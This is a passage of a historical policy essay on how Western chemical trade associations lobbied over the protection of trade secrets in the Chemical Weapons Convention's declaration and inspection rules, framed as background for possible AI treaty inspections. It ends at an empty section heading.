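# Chemical industry lobbying over confidentiality in the Chemical Weapons Convention, and what AI developers might ask of an AI treaty

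## The treaty, the chemical industry and its trade secrets

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It opened for signature in January 1993 and took effect in April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an international agency in The Hague, administers it. Member states must destroy any chemical weapons they hold and admit OPCW inspectors to commercial chemical plants that have never made a weapon. No earlier arms control treaty had required such inspections across a whole industry. Chemical companies in North America, Western Europe and Japan supported the ban, and they bargained for years over how much of their business the inspectors could see. A treaty on artificial intelligence that relied on inspections would put AI developers in a similar position.

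### Why the ban reaches civilian plants

Manufacturers use thiodiglycol, a sulfur-containing solvent, in ballpoint pen ink. A single reaction step turns it into sulfur mustard, the agent that injured skin, eyes and lungs in the First World War. The example comes from *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study of the treaty's effects on US industry by the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that advised Congress on technical questions. Nearly all the chemicals that go into warfare agents also go into pesticides, medicines, plastics or paints.

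The equipment is no more distinctive than the ingredients. Making a nuclear weapon takes a large, specialised and expensive industrial base, but a producer can make a chemical agent with commercial equipment sold almost anywhere. A careful producer would want corrosion-resistant reactors and special containment, which an inspector might notice. But a government that cared little about its workers, the environment or the product's shelf life could use standard reactors and replace them as they corroded. Satellite pictures therefore help little. To find out whether a plant makes ink solvent or mustard agent, inspectors have to go in, look at the equipment, take samples and check where the product went. A government's assurances about its own industry would not be enough either, since a company might make agents for a foreign buyer without its government knowing.

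Earlier treaties had barely affected private firms. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty brought inspectors to a fairly small number of civilian nuclear sites, and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let Soviet inspectors into two contractor-run plants in the United States. The chemical industry posed a much larger problem. The Office of Technology Assessment counted roughly 20,000 chemical manufacturing plants in the United States alone, with at least 25 in every state and about a third of the world's production capacity.

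### From the first ban to entry into force

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical weapons in war but left states free to make and store them. In 1972 a separate convention banned biological weapons entirely, without providing for inspections. Western governments would not accept a chemical weapons ban without inspections, because they thought chemical weapons were more useful on the battlefield and so more tempting to hide. The Soviet Union and its allies wanted each state to rely mainly on its own means of verification, and insisted that a state could refuse a foreign inspection. According to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks for the UN's disarmament research institute, this disagreement held up the negotiations in Geneva throughout the 1970s.

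In April 1984 the United States presented a complete draft treaty. Its most contentious article would have let members demand an inspection of another member's government facilities at 48 hours' notice, with no right of refusal. The Soviet Union objected that such measures were too intrusive and would disturb peaceful economic activity. Its position changed quickly under Mikhail Gorbachev, as did much else in Soviet policy, and in August 1987 Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze accepted short-notice inspections that the inspected state could not refuse. Bernauer found that once this obstacle was gone, the delegates' attention began to move from military questions to what they called industrial ones, which concerned how to verify that civilian plants were not making weapons. The chemical companies' secrets became a pressing subject for the diplomats at about this time.

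Iraq's use of gas against Iran, and its threat to use it again in the 1991 Gulf War, gave the talks urgency. Negotiators finished the text in early September 1992, and states began signing in Paris in January 1993. Most observers expected the treaty to take effect two years later, but it took four. *Establishing the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)*, a doctoral thesis (Moss, 2001), gives the date as 29 April 1997, 180 days after Hungary became the 65th state to ratify.

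### Declarations, inspections and schedules

Four terms recur in every argument between the industry and the negotiators.

- A *declaration* is a state's report to the OPCW on the relevant chemicals and plants on its territory. A national office compiles it from figures that the companies supply.
- A *routine inspection* is a visit to a declared plant to check that its activities match its declaration. It implies no suspicion.
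- A *challenge inspection* does imply suspicion. One member state believes that another is cheating and asks the OPCW to send a team, at short notice, to a particular site, which may be declared or undeclared, public or private.
- *Managed access* is the set of rules that lets the inspected side shield sensitive things from the team, for instance by draping a cover over a machine. In return it must give the inspectors enough, by that route or another, to settle whether the site complies with the treaty.

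How closely the OPCW monitors a plant depends largely on which chemicals the plant handles. An annex to the treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses. Many of the listed chemicals are precursors, which a producer can turn into a chemical weapons agent in one or more further steps.

| List | What it holds | Examples | Civilian use |
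|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Warfare agents and their final-stage precursors | Sulfur mustard, sarin, VX, ricin | Little or none |
| Schedule 2 | Other potential agents and important precursors | Thiodiglycol, the hallucinogen BZ, the pesticide Amiton | Low to moderate |
| Schedule 3 | Gases from the First World War and more distant precursors | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide, phosphorus trichloride | High |

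Schedule 1 carries the strictest controls and affects few companies, among them some drug makers whose cancer medicines are highly toxic. The commercial difficulties begin with Schedule 2, whose rules apply to firms that process or consume a listed chemical as well as to those that make it. They can therefore affect manufacturers of cars, electronics, paper or photographic materials that do not think of themselves as chemical companies. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that the industry produces in very large volumes. A much larger group of plants, the "other chemical production facilities", make unscheduled organic chemicals above a set tonnage and could in principle switch to making weapons.

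The schedules guide inspections but do not limit the ban, which covers any toxic chemical made for a purpose the treaty forbids, including compounds that nobody has yet invented. The Federation of American Scientists' *Annex on Chemicals*, a copy of the treaty text, expressly states that the lists are not a definition of chemical weapons. States can also lengthen the lists. Under the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, one ground for adding a chemical to Schedule 1 is that it has a structure closely related to that of an agent already there, and comparable properties. Members first amended the schedules in 2019, when they added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical to Schedule 1, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022).

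### The associations that spoke for the industry

Companies seldom dealt with the Geneva delegates individually. The most influential industry group was the Chemical Manufacturers Association (CMA), now the American Chemistry Council. Its 180 member companies owned more than 90 percent of US chemical production capacity, and it had backed a global ban since 1978, partly to influence the drafting.

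Smaller American producers had their own trade association, the Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association (SOCMA), with 225 members, though a company could belong to both associations. Many of the firms in SOCMA's part of the industry work in batches. A maker of bulk chemicals feeds raw materials into a reactor continuously and draws off the product at the same rate. A batch producer loads the reactor, varies the conditions during the run, empties it and may then make something quite different for the next customer. In the early 1990s, roughly 230 companies in the United States did batch work to order, most with fewer than 100 employees and annual sales below $40 million.

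In Europe the national associations worked together through a federation, CEFIC. The West German association and Britain's Chemical Industries Association also spoke for themselves, including at a conference of governments and industry in Canberra in September 1989. Both reported there that they had set up, or would soon set up, arrangements to police their own members' conduct. The Japan Chemical Industry Association and the Canadian Chemical Producers Association took part in the same round of meetings. According to Bernauer, CEFIC and the Japanese association held views close to the CMA's, supporting the treaty but demanding that it protect confidential business information. Losing commercial secrets was mainly a Western concern in Geneva, because Western economies had the most private companies with something to lose.

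These associations did not speak for every company. Most small firms lacked the time or staff to follow the negotiations, and many did not know that the treaty covered them. In early 1993 the US government's arms control agency invited 2,400 companies that dealt in listed chemicals to seminars on their coming obligations, but only 110 took part.

### What a chemical company keeps secret

Confidential business information is commercial data whose disclosure would help a competitor. It includes trade secrets in the narrow sense, such as a formula or a manufacturing process, and ordinary business facts like costs, suppliers, production schedules, expansion plans and customer lists.

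A chemical maker's product is often the least secret part of its business. Textbooks and journals describe how to synthesise most bulk chemicals, and any competent firm can follow the instructions. Whether a plant is profitable depends on how well it carries out the synthesis. One company may have found a catalyst (a substance that speeds a reaction or steers it towards the wanted product) that wastes less raw material. Another may know the exact order and timing in which to feed ingredients into the reactor, or a slight change of temperature or pressure at one step that raises the yield. A third may have a better way to isolate the product and recover the solvent. Each advantage may be worth only a few percent, but that can decide who makes money in a market where everyone sells the same molecule.

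Much of this knowledge is unpatented, and the Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons. First, US law grants a patent only for something novel, non-obvious and useful, and a refinement of a known process may fail that test however much money it saves. Second, in the early 1990s an American inventor had to publish a detailed description of the invention in exchange for a 17-year monopoly, and a rival could study the description and design a similar process that fell just outside the patent's claims. Third, some countries did not protect intellectual property and others did not apply their laws, so many companies doubted that they could enforce their patents abroad, and some regarded a published patent as "a license to steal".

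Secrecy avoids all three problems but makes inspections riskier. The patent office has already published most of what an inspector could learn from a patented process, whereas an inspector who works out an unpatented one may take the entire value of the secret from its owner. The law doesn't protect a trade secret against a competitor who discovers it independently, and it protects the secret at all only if the owner has taken concrete steps to keep it. A company that let visitors roam its plant without precautions might therefore weaken its legal position as well as reveal its methods.

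Theft is also hard to prove. A company that sues must show that somebody stole the information, but often the first sign of theft is a rival's product, sold at a price that doesn't include the cost of the research. Rohm and Haas, a Philadelphia manufacturer, spent more than five years investigating the loss of a secret formula for latex paint before tracing it to a competitor in Australia.

Some chemical companies had much more to lose than others. Makers of bulk chemicals rely on mature methods and compete largely on price, so they had fewer secrets to protect, although the theft of a more efficient process could still hurt them. Drug and pesticide companies had to recover large investments. A new pesticide took an average of ten years and $25 million to develop and test, and a new drug in the 1980s took about twelve years and $194 million.

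Small specialty firms were the most exposed. A custom producer might be expert in a single type of reaction, such as bromination, or serve a single market, such as photographic chemicals. Its survival could depend on doing that one thing slightly better or more cheaply than anyone else, whereas a large company that lost a process would have others. A trained chemical engineer might work out such a firm's method just by looking at how its pipes and vessels were arranged. The OPCW would need such engineers on its inspection teams, and many would come from the industry, some from competitors' home countries.

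### How much espionage there already was

The best figures available at the time of the negotiations come from a 1992 survey sponsored by the American Society for Industrial Security, and they are not very good. Its organisers sent a questionnaire to 5,000 US companies in many industries and received 246 anonymous replies (about 5 percent). Eleven came from chemical companies.

Eight of those eleven (73 percent) reported attempts to take their confidential information, against 49 percent of all respondents. The eight described 21 incidents. They gave a cost for only six, totaling $86.25 million, and did not explain how they calculated it. Thieves most often took customer lists, pricing data and details of manufacturing processes. Current or former employees were involved in 37 percent of the chemical incidents, and foreign companies or governments in 35 percent.

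The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that companies with a theft to report had more reason to respond to the survey. There were also only eleven respondents, so one company answering differently would have moved the 73 percent figure by nine points. The reported losses average about $14 million per costed incident, but one or two large losses could account for most of the total, and the cost of the other fifteen incidents is unknown. The survey supports the claim that some chemical companies were already losing valuable information, but it does not establish how common this was in the industry.

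It also could not measure the danger from treaty inspectors, who did not yet exist. The Office of Technology Assessment expected them to add only slightly to the spying that already went on. To steal a particular process under cover of an inspection, a rival would have to get its own agent onto the team inspecting the right plant, and the agent would have to know precisely what to look for. The rival would almost certainly find it easier and cheaper to hire, bribe or blackmail somebody who worked there.

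## How the chemical associations gained a part in the negotiations

American chemical companies, some of which had made poison gas during the First World War, lobbied successfully in the 1920s against Senate approval of the Geneva Protocol, a treaty against gas warfare. The United States did not ratify it until 1975. The Office of Technology Assessment traced the industry's change of mind to the Vietnam War. Public anger over napalm and Agent Orange, a herbicide that US forces sprayed on forests and crops, convinced the large manufacturers that military work could seriously damage their reputation, and they began to avoid any association with chemical warfare.

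The CMA backed a global ban from 1978 for three reasons. Its members no longer made chemical weapons, so they had no military business to lose. They could influence the terms by taking part in the talks, and might otherwise have to live with a treaty they disliked. Supporting a ban on poison gas would also improve the industry's image, which opposition would seriously harm.

For most of the next decade this support required very little of the association, because the talks were stuck. Bernauer dated the industry's interest in the negotiations to after 1986, when the talks accelerated and an agreement suddenly seemed possible. The CMA had approved of a ban in 1978, but it did not start to organise around one until then.

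Individual specialists had been talking to diplomats for longer than that. From 1974 Pugwash, an international movement of scientists concerned with disarmament, held workshops on a chemical weapons ban, and in the late 1970s it arranged visits to chemical plants in West Germany, the United States and Sweden. In *Civil Society, Chemical Industry and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Trapp (2012), a former OPCW official, describes the workshops as a place to discuss questions not yet ready for formal negotiation and credits them with bringing the views of industry and university experts into the talks.

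### The American policy of October 1987

The CMA's board of directors adopted a formal policy on 12 October 1987, about two months after the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections. The board committed the industry to work for the treaty. In return, it urged the US government to press for measures to protect confidential business information during inspections. It also opposed any expansion of the checks that negotiators were planning for civilian plants, arguing that no routine system could be foolproof.

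That argument suited the companies, but it had some merit. Even many inspections might miss a determined cheat, and each one would expose a law-abiding company to some risk. But a government that feared hidden production could also cite the chance of missing a cheat as a reason for wider checks. The delegates had no agreed way to settle the matter. According to Bernauer, they could not say what quantity of chemical weapons would be militarily significant, so they could not say how much cheating the inspections had to be able to detect.

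To pursue its policy, the CMA set up a Chemical Weapons Work Group of senior executives from ten large companies. Will Carpenter chaired the group, which met regularly with US officials to discuss unresolved questions in the talks. The witness list in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Ban Negotiation Issues* (1992), the record of a hearing that May, gives his other post as vice president of Monsanto's agriculture group. Monsanto had been one of the manufacturers of Agent Orange.

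The association's public spokesman was Kyle Olson. In November 1989 he published "The U.S. Chemical Industry Can Live With a Chemical Weapons Convention" in *Arms Control Today*. The title suggests tolerance of the convention more than enthusiasm for it, and Bernauer thought the article reflected the Western industry's beliefs well.

There is little evidence of what the directors said to each other. The agenda for the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *Executive Committee Meeting* (1988), held that September, lists "Chemical Warfare" among the board's business, for discussion if needed. The item above it is "Title III", almost certainly the 1986 law that made American plants disclose their hazardous chemicals to the surrounding community. The subject was still before the board a year after it adopted the policy, but a two-word heading doesn't show what the directors wanted or whether they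 disagreed.

### The European associations and the Rabta affair

CEFIC issued its own statement on 7 December 1987, eight weeks after the CMA. The surviving account, a footnote in Bernauer, does not give the statement's terms, so it is unclear whether CEFIC shared every American demand, in particular the opposition to wider routine checks. Most of the Western associations offered the negotiators advice on protecting confidential information, drafting the rules for inspections, reporting data, and organising the OPCW's staff. If the delegates accepted an association's advice on these subjects, the association would influence most of the rules that affected its members.

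British companies had a channel to their own negotiators before the CMA adopted its policy, so the Europeans were not simply following the Americans. In May 1987, five months before the CMA's decision, a British member of Parliament asked how the American draft treaty would affect the country's chemical industry. The minister, Tim Renton, replied that the government regularly discussed developments in Geneva with the industry, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament.

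West German companies had a harder time. In December 1988 the government in Bonn named five firms that prosecutors were investigating for illegally supplying Iraq with chemicals and equipment for chemical weapons. Then, on 1 January 1989, the *New York Times* reported that another German company, Imhausen-Chemie, had played a central role in designing a factory at Rabta in Libya. The US government believed the factory would make mustard gas and sarin, but Libya insisted it would make medicines. The May 1989 issue of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*, a quarterly from the Federation of American Scientists Fund, has a day-by-day chronology of the affair. At first the German authorities said they had found no sign of a crime. The American press attacked them for doing nothing, and relations between the US and West German governments soured.

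The German government had some reason to be cautious. For more than five years, German intelligence had believed that a different Libyan plant, equipped by German firms, was producing chemical weapons, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (Zanders and Remacle 1991), a collection of conference papers, suggests, as speculation, that this mistake slowed the government's response to Rabta. The German cabinet proposed tighter export laws in February 1989.

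The affair embarrassed an industry that was asking diplomats to trust its figures and to limit what inspectors could see. It also made limited inspections harder to defend. When Libya offered to let international inspectors into Rabta, the US State Department refused, because a weapons plant could quickly be made to look like a drug or fertiliser factory and one visit would prove nothing. All this must have weakened the standing of German companies. It is much less certain that the German association lost any influence in Geneva, and the case that it did rests on inference. The industry's clearest response came in Canberra in September 1989, when the German association announced that it would police its own members.

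### Meetings with the negotiators

Industry experts from the United States, Canada, Western Europe and Japan met in Switzerland in 1987, 1988 and 1989. At the best-documented meeting, on 26–30 June 1989, the CMA, CEFIC and the Canadian, Australian and Japanese associations held discussions among themselves and with the delegations to the talks. They could therefore agree on a common position and put it to the diplomats in the same week.

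By then confidentiality was already on the official agenda. In December 1988, as the negotiators prepared for their next session, they concentrated on four subjects besides their plans for trial inspections, and one of the four was the protection of confidential information during inspections. Early in 1989 the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body negotiating the treaty, assigned the confidentiality of industrial inspections to a working group. The group's discussions about the trade secrets of private Western companies were led by Andrej Cima, a diplomat from Czechoslovakia, where the chemical industry was state-owned.

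The delegates had a practical reason to listen to the associations, because governments would have to get the treaty through their parliaments, where a hostile chemical industry could cause trouble. Bernauer expected early consultation to remove possible sources of opposition before the votes. The associations therefore had considerable leverage without needing to threaten anybody.

### The Canberra conference

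The largest meeting between the industry and governments was originally planned as a conference on the growing trade in precursors and other technology for making chemical weapons. US Secretary of State James Baker announced on 6 March 1989 that Australia would host it. The United States and Australia both belonged to the Australia Group, an informal gathering of exporting states that coordinates controls on such goods. McCormack's *Some Australian Efforts to Promote Chemical Weapons Non-Proliferation and Disarmament* recounts that the group first met in 1985, after reports that Iraq had built its chemical arsenal with Western chemicals and equipment.

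Many developing countries disliked the plan because they regarded export controls as a way for rich countries to keep chemical technology to themselves. Ahmad Kamal, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, set out their fears in the *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin*. The greatest was that the treaty would create two classes of state. It would somehow protect the interests of "responsible" developed countries that already had stockpiles, while everybody else promised never to acquire chemical weapons. Kamal also warned that governments might use the ban as an excuse to withhold ordinary industrial technology. Some Middle Eastern states objected to giving up chemical weapons while a neighbour kept a nuclear option. Another concern was that countries with large chemical industries would demand extra weight on the treaty's executive council.

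The risk of a boycott led the organisers to change the conference's subject. On 13 June the Australian foreign minister, Gareth Evans, told the Geneva negotiators that the conference would support their work on the treaty. This did not fully reassure the Group of 21, the bloc of non-aligned and neutral countries in the talks. In August the group warned that the conference must not set up a parallel process, and repeated its opposition to any restrictions that would hamper the development of the chemical industry.

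The conference opened on 18 September 1989 and lasted five days. The Office of Technology Assessment counted about 400 delegates from more than 60 countries, and Bernauer counted 66 states. Libya and Syria stayed away. Delegates discussed inspections, the protection of commercial information, the structure of the future OPCW and the destruction of stockpiles.

On the third day the manufacturers announced a joint statement. They expressed their "unequivocal abhorrence of chemical warfare", called for the destruction of all chemical weapons and the plants that made them, and promised to work with governments towards a global ban. They also asked for a treaty that would protect the "free and non-discriminatory exchange of chemicals" and the transfer of technology for economic development. Tom Reynolds, Australia's chief industry delegate, said it was the first joint statement the world's chemical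 industry had made on any subject.

The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Makers Back Effort on Arms*, a report from the conference, says the major producers had previously been divided over inspections that would intrude on private companies to an unprecedented degree. It does not say which producers had supported the inspections and which had opposed them. American, European, Japanese and Australian industry representatives had negotiated privately for months, and the last difficulty was winning over developing countries, which worried that a ban would hold back their economies. The passage on free exchange looks like an answer to that worry. It also suited the large exporters, who stood to gain from fewer trade restrictions.

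Much of the publicity focused on the claim that the industry representatives spoke for about 95 percent of the world's chemical industry, but accounts differ on what the figure measures. The Office of Technology Assessment said those attending represented about 95 percent of the world's chemical production capacity, while the Los Angeles Times attributed the pledge to representatives of 95 percent of the world's chemical producers. The first version is much easier to believe, because a few large companies own most of the capacity, while the many small firms often belonged to no association involved in the talks. Neither account explains how the figure was calculated.

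It is also unclear who joined the statement. The Office of Technology Assessment attributed it to the trade associations of the United States, Australia, Canada, Japan and Western Europe. The newspaper listed Iran and Iraq among the parties. Perhaps a small group of associations wrote the text and a wider group endorsed it. If Iraq did endorse it, the pledge cannot have committed anyone to much, since Iraqi forces had used gas on a large scale only the year before.

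The CMA promised something more specific, a voluntary programme in which 175 American firms would review their export procedures, keep records of sensitive exports and report suspicious orders to the government. The programme also included employee training and a telephone line between the industry and the authorities. These measures dealt with the problem that Rabta had exposed, the sale of chemicals and equipment to a weapons programme, without involving plant inspections.

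### A permanent industry forum

The delegates in Canberra also announced an international chemical industry forum, which would meet in Geneva and replace the earlier informal arrangements. It would give practical advice on the treaty during the negotiations and on its implementation afterward. From then on the associations had a regular place in the process, although they had no vote and no formal part in drafting.

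The founders intended the forum to include companies from all over the world, but the Office of Technology Assessment lists as participants only the CMA, CEFIC, the Japanese, Canadian and Australian associations, and Britain's Chemical Industries Association. Europe was well represented, since the British association also belonged to CEFIC, but no association from a developing country appears on the list. The companies that Kamal's governments hoped to build up had no representative in the forum, and neither did most small Western firms.

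### Why the industry supported the ban

Supporting the treaty was, in Bernauer's words, "a hard choice". It meant more paperwork, higher costs and some risk of losing valuable secrets. One explanation for the industry's support is that it wanted to repair its reputation. Napalm and Agent Orange had made chemical companies a target for protesters, and in December 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A company in that position might well accept an expensive treaty if it helped to persuade the public and politicians that the industry acted responsibly.

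The desire for a better reputation is certainly part of the explanation, since the CMA's own reasons in 1978 included its image. But the association took its position six years before Bhopal, so the disaster cannot explain it. Nor does reputation explain why the industry became so active in late 1987, or why its executives spent years on the details of inspection procedures when a public endorsement would have taken much less work. The European evidence also suggests that there were other motives. CEFIC's members had no comparable history with Agent Orange, yet the federation took a similar position within weeks of the CMA.

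Another explanation is that the industry had nothing to lose, because it no longer made chemical weapons. This accounts well for the difference between the 1920s and 1978, but not for the industry's active support, since a company with no interest in weapons could have ignored the talks. Companies also stayed out of weapons partly by choice. In December 1987 the US Army began producing binary shells, in which two less dangerous chemicals combine to form nerve gas, and it needed commercial suppliers. In 1990 Occidental Chemical refused to sell it one of the ingredients. Such orders were worth very little to an industry whose shipments came to $292 billion in 1991, and a company that accepted one would have risked the kind of publicity the industry had been trying to avoid since Vietnam.

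The timing is most consistent with the associations wanting to influence a treaty that was probably coming anyway. The CMA and CEFIC both announced their positions within months of the Soviet concession on inspections. An industry that expected inspections had good reason to help write the rules. Brad Roberts, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, observed in 1992 that the companies thought they could accept the treaty only if governments designed the inspection procedures carefully and followed them scrupulously.

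Trade gave them a further reason to support the treaty. The Australia Group's members were restricting exports of more and more chemicals. In December 1988 they agreed to control the export of nine and kept a warning list of 35 others. Three years later Australia required licences for 59. The Office of Technology Assessment expected the treaty to eventually ease trade among its members, and thought this would be a strong incentive for American companies.

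These explanations are compatible, and they apply to different stages. The industry had good reason not to oppose a ban, given its reputation and its lack of any weapons business. The Soviet concession made the ban likely enough to be worth the executives' time.

### How much the associations changed the treaty

Industry leaders believed they had made a large difference. Carpenter said in the winter of 1992–93 that good communication had allowed them "to bring the diplomats to reality" about what would make the treaty technically sound. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed, concluding that the forum's participation had led to several provisions to limit how intrusive inspections could be and protect commercial information, especially in the procedures for inspecting plants.

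The agency's judgment is not independent evidence of what the industry achieved, because the agency relied partly on the same people. It quoted Carpenter's remark to support its conclusion, and Carpenter sat on the study's advisory panel. Olson and a CMA lawyer were among the expert reviewers. The agency did take responsibility for its own findings, and there is no sign that anybody misled it.

The forum also came too late to put confidentiality on the agenda. Diplomats were already working on it in late 1988, most of a year before the forum existed. The associations may have helped to raise the subject through their earlier meetings, or through governments such as Britain's. But those governments had their own secrets to protect. American negotiators often mentioned the chemical industry's concerns, but the Office of Technology Assessment considered military and intelligence secrets a much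 greater problem in the talks. Britain had proposed alternatives to full access during challenge inspections before the CMA adopted its 1987 policy. The treaty would very probably have included some protection for sensitive sites even if no chemical company had asked for it.

The CMA's opposition to wider routine checks is a better test because the industry wanted something specific and did not get it. The final treaty covers a broad range of civilian plants. But by June 1991 the associations had reversed their position and proposed inspections at many more plants. The negotiators accepted only part of that proposal because the US government, among others, wanted a narrower system.

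The associations did not control the final drafting either. In March 1992 Evans presented a complete text that the Australian government had prepared, with a suggested compromise on every unresolved issue. McCormack found that the chairman of the negotiating committee drew heavily on it for the final version. In McCormack's judgment, the talks would not have ended that year without it. McCormack set out to describe Australia's contribution and may have overstated it, but officials clearly did much of the work of turning competing demands into treaty language.

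The industry most plausibly influenced practical matters, such as how long an inspection should last, what inspectors need to see and how a plant can keep a process confidential without concealing a weapon. Diplomats depended on people who had run chemical plants to answer these questions, because few had done so themselves.

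## What companies had to declare and which plants could be inspected

The treaty mainly uses quantity thresholds to determine which companies must report to the OPCW and which may be inspected. Most of the chemicals it covers have two thresholds. A company above the lower one must supply figures for its government's declaration, and a company above the higher one must also accept routine inspections. The OPCW knows about many plants between the two thresholds but has no right to inspect them routinely.

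### Thresholds, notice and length of visits

The figures in the table come from the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, which has separate rules for each schedule and for other chemical production facilities. Quantities are per calendar year. PSF chemicals are unscheduled organic chemicals that contain phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, elements that are basic building blocks of warfare agents.

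| Chemicals | Declaration above | Inspection above | Notice | Longest visit | Visits per site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1, made for research or medicine | 100 g | 100 g | 24 hours | Depends on risk | Depends on risk |
| Schedule 2: BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 a year |
| Schedule 2: other potential agents | 100 kg | 1 tonne | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 a year |
| Schedule 2: precursors | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | 48 hours | 96 hours | 2 a year |
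| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes across the site | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 a year, within a national cap |
| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes across the site | 200 tonnes across the site | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 a year, within the same cap |
| PSF chemicals | 30 tonnes at one plant | 200 tonnes at one plant | 120 hours | 24 hours | 2 a year, within the same cap |

The inspected state can agree to a longer visit, and challenge inspections do not count towards the limit of two a year. The 200-tonne threshold is still in use. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that applies the treaty to American companies, has a 2026 notice on its web page *Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC)* about changes in inspection status for sites that will not make more than 200 tonnes of unscheduled organic chemicals that year.

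A laboratory that makes less than 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research or medicine has nothing to declare. A facility that makes more needs its government's approval, may not exceed 10 kilograms a year, and must accept regular inspections and monitoring instruments. Work on defences against chemical weapons has no exemption for small quantities. The 10-kilogram figure is a production limit, but a study by the Office of Technology Assessment listed it as the threshold for inspecting Schedule 1 production. A footnote in the study correctly gives 100 grams.

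The treaty's general inspection rules set the notice period for Schedule 1. In the copy published by the Federation of American Scientists, the period is 72 hours before a first visit and 24 hours before later ones, counted to the team's arrival at the country's point of entry. For all other chemicals, the notice period runs until the team reaches the plant site.

The Schedule 2 rules also cover firms that process or consume a listed chemical. Processing means a physical operation such as purifying or blending, and consumption means converting the chemical into another one through a reaction. The rules also cover activity in the previous three years, so a manufacturer that used 12 tonnes of thiodiglycol in one year and none afterwards would remain open to inspection for the next three.

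Only producers have to declare a Schedule 3 chemical. A company can buy and use thousands of tonnes of phosgene without filing a plant declaration. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (June 1992), by the chairman of the negotiating committee, links this exemption to a compromise over which chemicals to list. The exemption spared a very large number of customers from filing declarations, but it also means that declarations don't show what buyers did with the chemicals.

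The rules for unscheduled chemicals exempt sites that make only explosives or hydrocarbons. Other regulations already covered explosives, and the hydrocarbon exemption means that oil refineries don't have to be declared.

### Plants and plant sites

A plant site is a whole works, which may contain several plants. The chairman wrote in his note that this apparently technical distinction had acquired "a surprising political prominence" and caused some of the hardest problems in the talks. He settled on declaring sites and inspecting plants, so that governments would not have to list every plant making unscheduled chemicals and inspectors would concentrate on the relevant part of a site. He expected this to meet concerns about undue interference with industry.

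A site has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical only if one of its plants makes more than 30 tonnes of it, but the OPCW can inspect the site if its total exceeds 200 tonnes. Two plants making 150 tonnes each on the same site would be open to inspection together, though neither would be alone. On a literal reading, ten plants making 25 tonnes each could produce 250 tonnes without declaring any of it. A government trying to hide production might accept this arrangement, even though it would be an odd way to run a chemical business.

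Notice and visiting time vary with the danger of the chemicals. A Schedule 2 company gets two days' warning of an inspection that may last four days, while a Schedule 3 producer gets five days' warning of a one-day inspection. More warning and a shorter visit help a company protect trade secrets, because it has longer to cover its equipment and the inspectors have less time to look around, but they also make cheating easier. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that a violator might decontaminate its production line before the inspectors arrived, and that on-site tests might then be inconclusive.

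### The contents of a declaration

A Schedule 2 declaration would interest a competitor. It gives the chemical's name and structure, the plant's location down to the building, and the plant's capacity to make the chemical. It also gives the total amounts the site produced, processed, consumed, imported and exported. The company has to say what the chemical was for and whether it went to another manufacturer, a trader or somebody else. The first declaration covers the previous three years, and later ones cover the previous year and forecast the next, including when production will take place.

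Chemical companies normally keep their capacity, production schedules and expansion plans confidential. The forecasts are also difficult for custom producers, which often do not know what their customers will order. The government must file each forecast at least 60 days before the year begins, and must declare any additional work at least five days before it starts. The Office of Technology Assessment expected small batch firms to amend their reports fairly often, with fewer staff to do it.

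The extra paperwork was bearable for large American companies, which already reported to the Environmental Protection Agency, the workplace safety regulator, the Census Bureau and hundreds of state and local bodies. At one manufacturer with about 50,000 employees, some 1,700 people spent most of their time on the environmental and statistical data that regulators required. Will Carpenter of the CMA's work group called the treaty's additional costs "incremental" and ultimately acceptable.

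Companies would have to produce a new set of figures because the government could not send its existing files to The Hague. American environmental laws covered different chemicals, sometimes had higher thresholds and later deadlines, and did not permit agencies to give companies' data to an international organisation.

### How a rival could combine separate filings

The CMA had commissioned a study of what outsiders could learn from the reports companies already filed. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the study found that a trained engineer could sometimes work out a company's technological secrets by combining pieces of data with other available information, even if no single piece deserved protection as a trade secret. It also found that many chemical companies obtained their competitors' compliance reports under false pretences, by hiring law firms or consultants as anonymous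 intermediaries.

A simple calculation illustrates the first finding. Suppose a public filing shows that a site disposed of 25 tonnes of a toxic by-product in a year. Such a filing is plausible, because American companies had to publish their releases of 317 toxic chemicals and the government put the data in an online database. A rival could learn little about the process from this figure without knowing the plant's output. But if another filing shows that the plant made 250 tonnes of product, the rival can calculate that the process creates 0.1 tonnes of by-product per tonne of product. This gives it a fair idea of how efficient the process is compared with its own.

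If the second filing gives output only as between 200 and 1,000 tonnes, the answer is between 0.025 and 0.125. The rival learns almost nothing useful from a fivefold range, because an advantage of a few percent can be worth having in this industry.

The CMA paid for the study and had an interest in the result. The claim that an engineer could reconstruct a secret is also weaker than a claim that engineers regularly did so. The finding about false pretences is easier to believe, because it embarrassed the association's own industry. The Office of Technology Assessment accepted that some information leaked from regulators, but thought American agencies generally protected it well.

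The association used the study mainly to argue for better protection of data that companies would give the US government under the treaty. The study was still recent in August 1993, nearly a year after negotiators had finished the text, so it may have come too late to influence the treaty's reporting rules. But it gives the best explanation of why the industry would prefer broad ranges to exact figures. In 1993 American industry representatives were also asking for reporting rules that required only the information essential to verifying compliance. A range meets that standard when the check doesn't depend on the exact figure.

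### Where the treaty accepted ranges

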